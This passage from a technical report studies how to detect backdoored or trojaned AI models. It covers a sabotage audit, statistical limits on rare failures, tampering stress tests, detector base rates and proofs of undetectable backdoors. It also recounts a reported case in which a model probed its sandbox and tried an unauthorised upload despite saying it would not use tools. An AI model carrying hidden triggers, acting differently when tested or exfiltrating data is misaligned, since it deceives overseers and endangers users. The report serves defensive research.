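An automated agent used some 700 scenarios to produce about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to classify the five models as saboteurs or harmless, and classified all of them correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

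The agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual conversations, the agent almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The agent might have found all three alone if the two harmless versions used for comparison had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, which scored much better than they did.

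Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the scenarios already included work for Anthropic. The scenarios would probably never have included a rare trigger string.

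## Estimating failures that tests did not reach

Tests that find no failures put some limit on how often a model can fail. The simplest calculation needs only the number of tests. Other methods also use the model's chance of failing on each query, or its behaviour under harsher treatment than any user could give it. Most of these methods assume something about the inputs the model will receive after release, and a trojan can make that assumption false.

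### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of the queries it will receive, and a tester draws $n$ queries independently from the same source. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3.0$. If the failure rate were higher than $3/n$, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore call $3/n$ a 95% upper bound, and they call the shortcut the *rule of three*.

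After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. For a model that answers ten million queries a day, that allows

$$0.0003 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 3{,}000$$

failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 3,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million clean tests, as many queries as the deployed model answers in three days.

The bound also requires independent tests. If a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each, the 10,000 clean answers come from only 100 prompts, so up to 3% of all prompts could still cause a failure almost every time. The grader must also detect failures. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

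*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on prompts that resemble real use. Even with realistic prompts, the estimate loses precision once the misbehaviour is rare enough.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Two queries that both pass a test can carry very different risks, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. One query might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and another once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. They define the *elicitation probability* of a query $x$ as

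$$p(x) = \Pr_{o \sim \text{model}(x)}[B(o) = 1]$$

where $o$ is a random answer to the query and $B(o)$ equals 1 if the answer shows the behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. In a deployment of $n$ queries, the riskiest one should have a probability near $Q(n)$.

A test with 1,000 queries cannot measure $Q(100{,}000)$ directly, so the method extrapolates. It first converts each elicitation probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. It then relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls roughly in a straight line:

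$$\log \Pr(\psi_i > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

with $a$ negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ then gives the forecast:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

Suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has a probability of one in a million. Then one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000, and one in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million. A line through these two points alone has $a \approx -5.68$ and $b \approx -19.5$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then divides $-\log p$ by 1.5, which gives the following forecasts.

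| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who took one answer from each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen only safe answers. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries would include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

Estimating such small probabilities by sampling would take a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single run per query. They used 100,000 machine-written queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and tested two older Claude models and their base versions. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the results for up to 90,000, or up to 500,000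 in one experiment.

The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, fit to the ten highest | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
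| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer should therefore not rely on a single forecast. The method does tend to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. It underestimated the riskiest query only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

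The researchers also tried a more realistic measure, the share of sampled answers that contained a key piece of harmful information. On this measure, the forecasts for the riskiest query were off by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the probability of such an answer would exceed 50%.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option. Developers most need a forecast in that situation.

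All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Jones and colleagues need test queries with a measurable chance of failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, consider models that always output their most likely next token, so that each input either causes the behaviour or doesn't. They estimate

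$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t]$$

which is the chance that a random input $x$ from a distribution $D$ makes the model $M$ output a particular token $t$.

The researchers tested three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight input distributions, such as random English words or random fragments of Python code. To find the true probability of each output token, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would usually have found no inputs that produced the target token.

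*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, in which the behaviour is more common, and corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an input under the original distribution, the estimate from $n$ samples is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x_i) = t]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose that $q$ makes every triggering input 100,000 times as common. If 100 of 1,000 samples produce the target, each counts as only 1/100,000 of a hit, and the estimate is one in a million.

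Wu and Hilton built $q$ in two ways. The first used gradients to favour tokens that make the target more likely, treating each position separately. The second changed one token at a time, using a rule adapted from GCG, so it could also find tokens that work only in combination.

*Activation extrapolation* doesn't need to find any input that causes the behaviour. Wu and Hilton's main version runs the model on $n$ ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the output. It splits each activation into a part $a_i$, along a direction that matters for the target, and a remainder $b_i$. It then combines every $a_i$ with every $b_j$ and counts how many combinations would produce the target:

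$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\big|\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \in S\}\big|$$

where $S$ is the set of activations that lead to the target. About 65,000 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. If they don't, some of the combinations could never occur in the real model, and the estimate will be biased.

To score an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$, Wu and Hilton used

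$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4 and one ten times too low scores about 6.7, so the measure penalizes underestimates, which give false reassurance, more heavily. These are the averages over the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
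| Extrapolation from a normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation by recombining activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, one token at a time | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but even its scores are about as bad as those of an estimate that is always ten times too high. The scores also make every method look better than it would in real testing, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which a real tester would not have.

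Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising because importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the behaviour. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Later estimation methods

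Some newer methods divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. A tester scores how close each input comes to the behaviour, keeps the closest tenth, generates similar inputs and repeats. If five such steps reach the behaviour, its probability is about $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied this idea to activations and tested it on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. They found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method was closer to the truth on average but less consistent between tokens.

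The new method generally performed best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. Recombining activations performed best when underestimates were penalized much more, because it mostly overestimated, so a tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it. But these experiments used the same tiny models, and the activations that the new method finds may not correspond to any actual text.

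Eshra and colleagues apply the step-by-step approach to prompts instead, so they need only query access. They turn random numbers into strings of tokens, which gives a prompt distribution that other testers can reproduce. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts are artificial, and they describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

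Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure elicitation probabilities with less computation. They first showed that checking only one answer per request can miss harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests, but after 10,000 attempts at each request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

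To estimate these probabilities with fewer attempts, the researchers used activation steering to make an unsafe version of the model. They sampled answers from that version, then used importance sampling to correct for the difference between it and the original. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that harmless changes to a request's wording could change the probability of an unsafe answer by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another, although a set of such estimates helped them forecast harm on new requests.

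Other researchers have extended these ideas to longer outputs and to agents. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies rare properties of whole passages of text and looks for warning signs that a developer could monitor with little compute while the model is still writing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that their results on a small set of tasks better predict their worst result on a much larger set.

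### Stress tests harsher than deployment

Engineers often test a structure under a heavier load than it will ever carry. Casper gives the example of a building designed for five times its maximum load, and suggests the same approach for AI models. As well as searching for harmful inputs, a tester can disturb the model's activations, as in latent adversarial training, or briefly fine-tune the model. If the model still behaves well, it may also withstand inputs nobody has thought of.

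Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone *unlearning*, training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case about dangerous biology. They tried five kinds of held-out input attack and six kinds of tampering on each version. The tampering included disturbing activations, removing 15% of the weights and fine-tuning on a small number of examples.

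The table shows the share of multiple-choice biology questions that some of the models answered correctly. Guessing would give about 0.25.

| Unlearning method | Without attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

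Fine-tuning quickly restored the unlearned knowledge in most models. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. TAR was the most resistant method, but it had also badly damaged the model's general abilities.

For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. Che and colleagues then tried an input attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the people building the defences had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, so its result was usually a safe overestimate of what an unfamiliar input could achieve.

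However, the overestimate can be very large. Fine-tuning made representation rerouting and ELM look almost equally weak, although input attacks recovered much less from representation rerouting. Milder tampering better predicted which models would be vulnerable to input attacks. The effects of removing weights, disturbing activations and fine-tuning on unrelated text were all positively correlated with the success of those attacks. The correlations were weaker for the institute's attack, and only removing weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text remained clearly useful for predicting its success.

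Tampering also provided some information that input attacks did not. When the researchers used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under input attacks, the correlation was 0.83 if the four could include tampering and 0.77 if they could not. But after they adjusted for the models' overall scores, success on one set of biology questions was a poor predictor of success on another set from the institute.

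The main experiments all used versions of one model. A smaller experiment tested nine models against jailbreaks. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

### How a trigger defeats these estimates

The rule of three remains valid for a trojan if the test queries come from the deployment distribution. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the trigger always causes a failure. Ten thousand tests will probably find no failures. At ten million queries a day, the rule then gives an upper bound of 3,000 failures a day, which is above the true average of 100. But an attacker can decide when the trigger appears. If it is absent throughout testing and the attacker sends it 50,000 times on the day after release, the bound is wrong because the test queries and the deployment queries come from different distributions.

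Forecasts from the riskiest queries can fail even when new queries come from the same source as the test queries. They assume that the riskiest test queries show how risk grows in larger samples. A trojan can leave the elicitation probability as low as in a clean model on ordinary queries, then raise it to nearly 1 when the trigger appears. In the earlier example, the line through the test results predicted a highest probability of 6.5% among a million queries. If one query in 100,000 contained a reliable trigger, about ten of that million would produce the failure almost every time. A test of 1,000 queries would have only about a 1% chance of including a query with the trigger.

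Wu and Hilton suggest a different approach for models that might behave well only during testing. The tester would choose a distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But if the distribution were uniform over all five-token strings, any one trigger would be more than 10 trillion times rarer than the rarest events in their experiments.

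Importance sampling would have to find the trigger first, which the gradient searches in ToxScreen failed to do. Step-by-step methods need inputs that get gradually closer to the behaviour, and a trojan that responds only to the complete trigger may provide none. Inexact triggers that still work would give the search some intermediate steps. Extrapolation from activations doesn't need the trigger, but ordinary activations must contain some sign of what the trigger would do.

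Stress tests don't depend on a sample of deployment queries, but they assume that tampering and unfamiliar inputs bring out the same weakness. Che and colleagues tested suppressed knowledge and refusals, but not planted triggers. Fine-tuning on insecure code would make even a clean model write insecure code, so that result would not reveal a trojan. Fine-tuning on harmless text may leave a trojan inactive, as it did in the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained. A tester would at least need to apply the same tampering to a clean model and compare the results.

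A tester who suspects particular triggers can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate for each one. For example, if 300 independently chosen prompts that give the year as 2027 produce no failures, the tester can bound the failure rate on such prompts at about 1%. Doing the same for 40 years would take 12,000 tests.

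## Interpreting an alarm or a clean result

If trojans are rare, most models that a detector flags will be clean, even if the detector is fairly accurate. A clean result can also mislead, because the model may have a kind of trojan that the detector cannot detect.

### The base rate

The detector that Zeng and colleagues built for edited neurons flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. Suppose that a model-hosting site runs it on 10,000 models, and that attackers have edited 1% of them. The 1% is only an assumption, since nobody knows the real share. The detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited models, along with about 958 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is then

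$$\frac{91}{91 + 958} \approx 9\%$$

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a trojan (the *base rate*), $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$P(\text{trojan} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}, \qquad P(\text{trojan} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{\pi (1-s)}{\pi (1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

The table applies these formulas to the same detector with other base rates.

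| Share of models that are edited | Chance that a flagged model is edited | Chance that an unflagged model is edited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 51% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 90% | 8.7% |

At any base rate, an alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of an edit by $s/f$, or about 9.4. That justifies a closer look but rarely outright rejection of a model. A company checking a single download has to estimate $\pi$ itself, and the estimate should be higher for an anonymous upload than for an official release.

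The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. At a base rate of 1%, 32% of alarms would be real if the false positive rate were 2%, but only 3% if it were 26%.

A test with no false alarms can leave even more doubt. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but the highest false positive rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is

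$$1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 21\%$$

If the true false-alarm rate were that high and 1% of models had trojans, only about 4% of the scanner's alarms would be real. By the rule of three, the researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to lower the upper bound on that rate to 1%. This scanner's alarms do at least come with a candidate trigger that an investigator can test, which is much more useful than a score alone.

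Running a second detector can help. If it had the same error rates as Zeng and colleagues' detector and made its mistakes independently, two alarms would raise the probability of an edit from 9% to 47%. But detectors tend to make mistakes on the same models. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector in 12 rounds of the TrojAI competition and looked for clean models that at least half the teams had misclassified. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, and in two rounds such models made up 14% of the clean ones.

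Combining detectors from different teams still improved the results. In one image round, a classifier that used five detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.149, compared with 0.233 for the best classifier limited to one team's detectors. But learning to combine the outputs again took many example models.

### Natural trojans

Even when nobody has tampered with a flagged model, the detector may have found a real weakness. A natural trojan usually comes from a shortcut in the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that learns to associate football pitches with schools. If a military base has a pitch, the classifier may label it a school, and an enemy who knew this could build a pitch on purpose.

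The TrojAI organisers attacked clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers to find out how closely natural trojans resemble planted ones. The planted triggers included small polygons on the sign. For each classifier, the organisers used a gradient search to create patches designed to make it misread the sign. The patches came in three sizes and were placed on the sign or in the background. The organisers repeated each search five times from different random starting points.

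Large patches often worked on both trojaned and clean models. Small patches on the sign, about the size of a real trigger, usually worked less well, and only trojaned models had a group of them with very high success rates. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a type of sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the attacker's chosen label, just as the trigger does.

Once the organisers set aside every patch that shared a label with a planted trigger, the success rates for clean and trojaned models were similar. None of the remaining small patches on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The organisers also tried small patches of random noise and small pictures of unfamiliar signs. Success rates for these were almost always below 10%, so the effect depended on the patch's design and not just on covering part of the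 sign.

An investigator can use the same comparison as a check by reconstructing a trigger no larger than an attacker would plausibly use, then measuring its success rate on new inputs in both the suspect model and clean models trained for the same task. A rate near 100% in the suspect model and far lower in every clean model suggests that someone planted a trojan. A rate of 50% could mean a natural weakness or a weak trojan. For example, one of Zeng and colleagues' edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B produced the attacker's command in only 51% of triggered tests.

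Some clean models seem more likely than others to cause false alarms. Reese and colleagues compared the training settings of clean models that were often misclassified with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In some rounds, the misclassified models had undergone stronger adversarial training, so defending a model against adversarial inputs may make it look as if it has a trojan. In one text round, half of the misclassified models had been trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. But these patterns did not appear in every round. Reese and colleagues also tested many settings one at a time, which would produce some apparent patterns by chance, and they did not establish a cause.

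They also tried to find natural trojans directly, by checking whether a feature unrelated to the correct label changes a model's error rate. If a model has error rate $p$ on $n$ images with the feature and $p'$ on $n'$ images without it, and $\bar{p}$ is the rate for both groups together, the score is

$$z = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

In a test on satellite images, military facilities photographed between 8 and 9 in the morning had one of the largest scores, −14.3. Chance would almost never produce such a difference in one comparison. However, the organisers reported the most extreme score from many possible time windows, and a small difference can produce a large score when the sample is large. If the error rate is 25% on 1,000 images with a feature and 35% on 9,000 without it, the score is about −6.3. With ten times as many images,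 the score would be −20, even though the error rates would be the same. The time of day may also be a proxy for something else, such as the part of the world in the photograph.

Glitch tokens in language models can also look like planted triggers, so an investigator should check whether a suspicious string contains one.

### Jailbreaks and chance errors

A search for a trigger in a language model may find a general jailbreak instead, as the gradient searches in ToxScreen did. The simplest check is to try the string on a clean model of the same type. Hughes and colleagues trained a clean control for every configuration, using the same data without the poisoned examples. An investigator who has the parent model can use that instead. If the string works about equally well on both models, it is probably a jailbreak. If it works only on the suspect model, a trojan becomes more likely. But some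 jailbreaks also fail to transfer, so several strings from separate searches are better evidence than one.

Hughes and colleagues also found that trojans and jailbreaks work through different mechanisms in the model's weights, which helped them filter out false triggers. Poisoning made some of their models broadly easy to jailbreak and gave some unusual scores on tests of truthfulness. A model that almost any string can jailbreak is therefore suspect even if none of the strings is the trigger, although poor safety training could have the same effect.

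Long searches also produce apparent triggers by chance. Suppose a model shows the feared behaviour on 2% of ordinary prompts, and a tester tries 24,000 candidate strings on 150 prompts each. If none of the strings has any effect, each will still be followed by the behaviour about three times on average, and around 23 of them will be followed by it ten times or more and look like triggers. Testers can catch these false alarms by choosing the best candidates on one set of prompts and retesting them on another. A real trigger should keep most of its apparent effect, while a string that scored high by chance should fall back to about 2%.

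A single strange output is harder to interpret because there may be no candidate trigger to retest. The tester can repeat the whole task, then change one detail at a time.

### The Qwen upload attempt

An incident in October 2026 shows how difficult this can be. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, by the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere ran the model in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no internet access. The task, part of a Microsoft benchmark, was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads.

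*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools were available and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, but the sandbox blocked the upload. Just before the attempt, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

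News coverage adds little independent confirmation. Reuters and AsiaOne both repeat Cohere's account in articles titled *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), and AsiaOne adds that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment. Cohere also has a commercial interest, since it sells competing models to governments. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), Cohere released the raw records and a script so that others could try to reproduce the behaviour.

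Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. We would expect both results from a chance error, but one normal repeat is weak evidence. A trojan that fired on half of its triggered prompts would produce a normal output on a single repeat half the time, and a reliable trojan with a rare trigger could have the same low overall rate.

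To look for the cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of endings. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of endings with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour. The chance of an upload in a new task is

$$P(\text{upload}) = P(\text{command started}) \times P(\text{upload} \mid \text{command started})$$

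and a test that supplies the start of the command measures only the last factor.

The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Each replay started just before the model named the destination (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). The 64 completions contained 52 different hosts, some of them invalid. If each completion named one host, no host can have appeared in more than $64 - 51 = 13$ replays, or 20% of them. A trojan built to send data to one server would probably have named that server much more often. In some replays that started earlier in the command, Check Point found that swapping the order of two download tools changed how often the model went on to use the network.

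These results count against a trojan with a fixed destination. They do not rule out one that starts an upload and leaves the model to make up the address, but an attacker would gain little from that. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) states that the address in the original attempt did not exist. If so, the model probably invented it, though someone could later claim the address and receive any data sent there.

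Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report says researchers thought the behaviour was probably a by-product of messy training environments. One early sceptic who studied the records found strong evidence that the model invents suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a trojan. The most likely explanation is therefore a rare failure that the model learned in training.

A better test would run the whole task from the start many times, on this model and on a comparable one. But if the chance of an upload on this task were one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing another. A company can decide what the model may do before then. At Cohere's upper limit, a service handling ten million agent turns a week could see 100 such calls. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomous authority from the model. Whatever caused this attempt,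 an agent that writes detection rules doesn't need to upload files to arbitrary addresses.

### Clean results from detectors

A detector's clean result is most informative when the suspect model resembles the models on which the developers measured the detector's accuracy. Reese and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first compared detectors' scores on the example models that competition teams could study with their scores on two sets of hidden models. Teams had received scores for one hidden set during the competition, and the other was held back until the end.

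Many detectors did better on the example models than on the hidden ones, which suggests they had partly memorised the examples. In the February 2021 image round, several early entries from one team did very well on the examples and poorly on both hidden sets. A later entry did worse on the examples but better on the hidden models. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so teams do not seem to have tuned their detectors to the first hidden set through repeated submissions.

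The organisers then ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on models from their own round, in December 2020, but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team's later detectors transferred better. The comparison covered only image classifiers, because a detector built for one type of model often cannot run on another. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work on images often fail on language models, and that adapting them took the teams a lot of work.

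A tester can check whether a detector works on models like the suspect model by planting trojans in some copies of a similar model, leaving other copies clean, and running the detector on all of them. If the detector misses the planted trojans, its clean result for the suspect model is weak evidence that the model has no trojan.

The kind of trojan matters as much as the kind of model. Suppose that only a share $v$ of trojaned models contain the kind that a detector was built for, and that the detector flags the others no more often than clean models. Its overall detection rate is then

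$$s' = v s + (1 - v) f$$

At a base rate of 1%, a clean result from Zeng and colleagues' detector lowers the probability of a trojan to about 0.1% if all trojans are edits of the kind it was built to detect. The probability falls only to about 0.55% if half are, and to 0.91% if a tenth are.

A test that uses the right trigger can also miss a trojan that fires only some of the time. The calculation behind the rule of three gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. It gives five attempts for the edited model, with its success rate of 51%, and about 850 for the rare string in Hu and colleagues' agents, with an estimated rate of 0.35% per attempt. TrojAI's organisers designed most of their triggers to work almost every time, so detectors may do worse on weaker trojans than their competition scores suggest.

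### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some trojans are *undetectable* under standard cryptographic assumptions, meaning that no efficient test can tell the trojaned model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. For such a trojan, $s$ and $f$ are practically equal in every efficient test, so neither an alarm nor a clean result changes the odds that the model has a trojan.

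Their result for black-box access uses *digital signatures*, like those on signed model records, which anyone can check but only the holder of the secret key can feasibly produce. The attacker adds such a check to an ordinary model $f$. If $m$ and $\sigma$ are two parts of the input $x$, the altered model is

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} \text{target output} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

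The attacker can turn an input into a trigger by making small changes to it that encode a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference from a clean model. The construction works for any model, but it does not hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights. That person might recognise the extra computation, even if they could not produce a trigger.

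Their result for white-box access is stronger but covers fewer models. It applies to *random-feature learning*, in which the training program creates many random features of the input, keeps them fixed and trains only a final layer that combines them. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers used to create the features. The altered features contain a secret pattern that only the attacker can use. Under the cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish them from ordinary random features, even one with access to the architecture, the weights and the training data.

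Current language models are not trained this way, because training adjusts all or nearly all of their weights. The white-box theorem therefore does not show that anyone can hide an undetectable trojan in one of them. But *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. Draguns and colleagues claim that a defender who reads the weights still cannot find an input that activates the trojan. This claim is narrower than undetectability, because the defender may notice that the weights are unusual.

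### When defence is still possible

A defender can sometimes catch a trojan's trigger without recognising that the model is trojaned. Kaneko summarises work by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues on a game in which the attacker picks a trojaned function from an agreed class and the defender has to flag the trigger when it arrives. They proved that the defender can do this efficiently if the class is *efficiently learnable*, meaning a program can learn any function in it to good accuracy from a reasonable number of examples.

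The defender can use the suspect model to label random inputs and train a fresh model on those labels. The trigger almost never appears in these inputs, so the fresh model learns the normal behaviour. The defender then runs both models on each new input and treats a disagreement as a warning. The activation-matching method tested on language models uses a similar idea, although the theorem does not cover it.

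Christiano and colleagues also proved that, if *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, some classes of functions are too rich for any efficient defender to win, including the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of the same size that compute the same function. The result covers the worst case, in which the attacker may choose any function in the class. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend.

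In later work, Goldwasser and others showed that a defender can sometimes neutralise a trojan without detecting it, an approach they call *oblivious defence*. It depends on knowing something about the structure of the correct answers. The simplest case is a rule $g$ with the property that $g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r)$. Instead of asking the suspect model $f$ for its answer to $x$, the defender picks a random $r$ and calculates

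$$f(x + r) - f(r)$$

If the set of inputs is suitable, $r$ and $x + r$ are each random inputs, even when $x$ contains the trigger. If the model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of random inputs, the result is wrong with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. Repeating the calculation with other values of $r$ and taking the most common answer makes an error less likely.

This method also works against undetectable trojans, because the defender never tries to find out whether the model has one. But it requires the correct answers to follow a rule with a suitable structure. It does not carry over directly to chatbots or coding agents, because adding a random request to a user's request and subtracting the two answers would not produce a sensible reply.

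### Trojans planted through poisoned labels

Many attackers can poison training data but cannot control the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko proved that such an attacker cannot cryptographically protect a trigger rule that enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The training process has to learn when the trojan should fire, and a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat that process and learn the same rule.

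Let $V(x)$ equal 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. If the trojan fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the trojaned model is itself a classifier for $V$ with an error rate of at most

$$\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

An attacker can plant a rule this way only if it can be learned, so a defender can learn it too.

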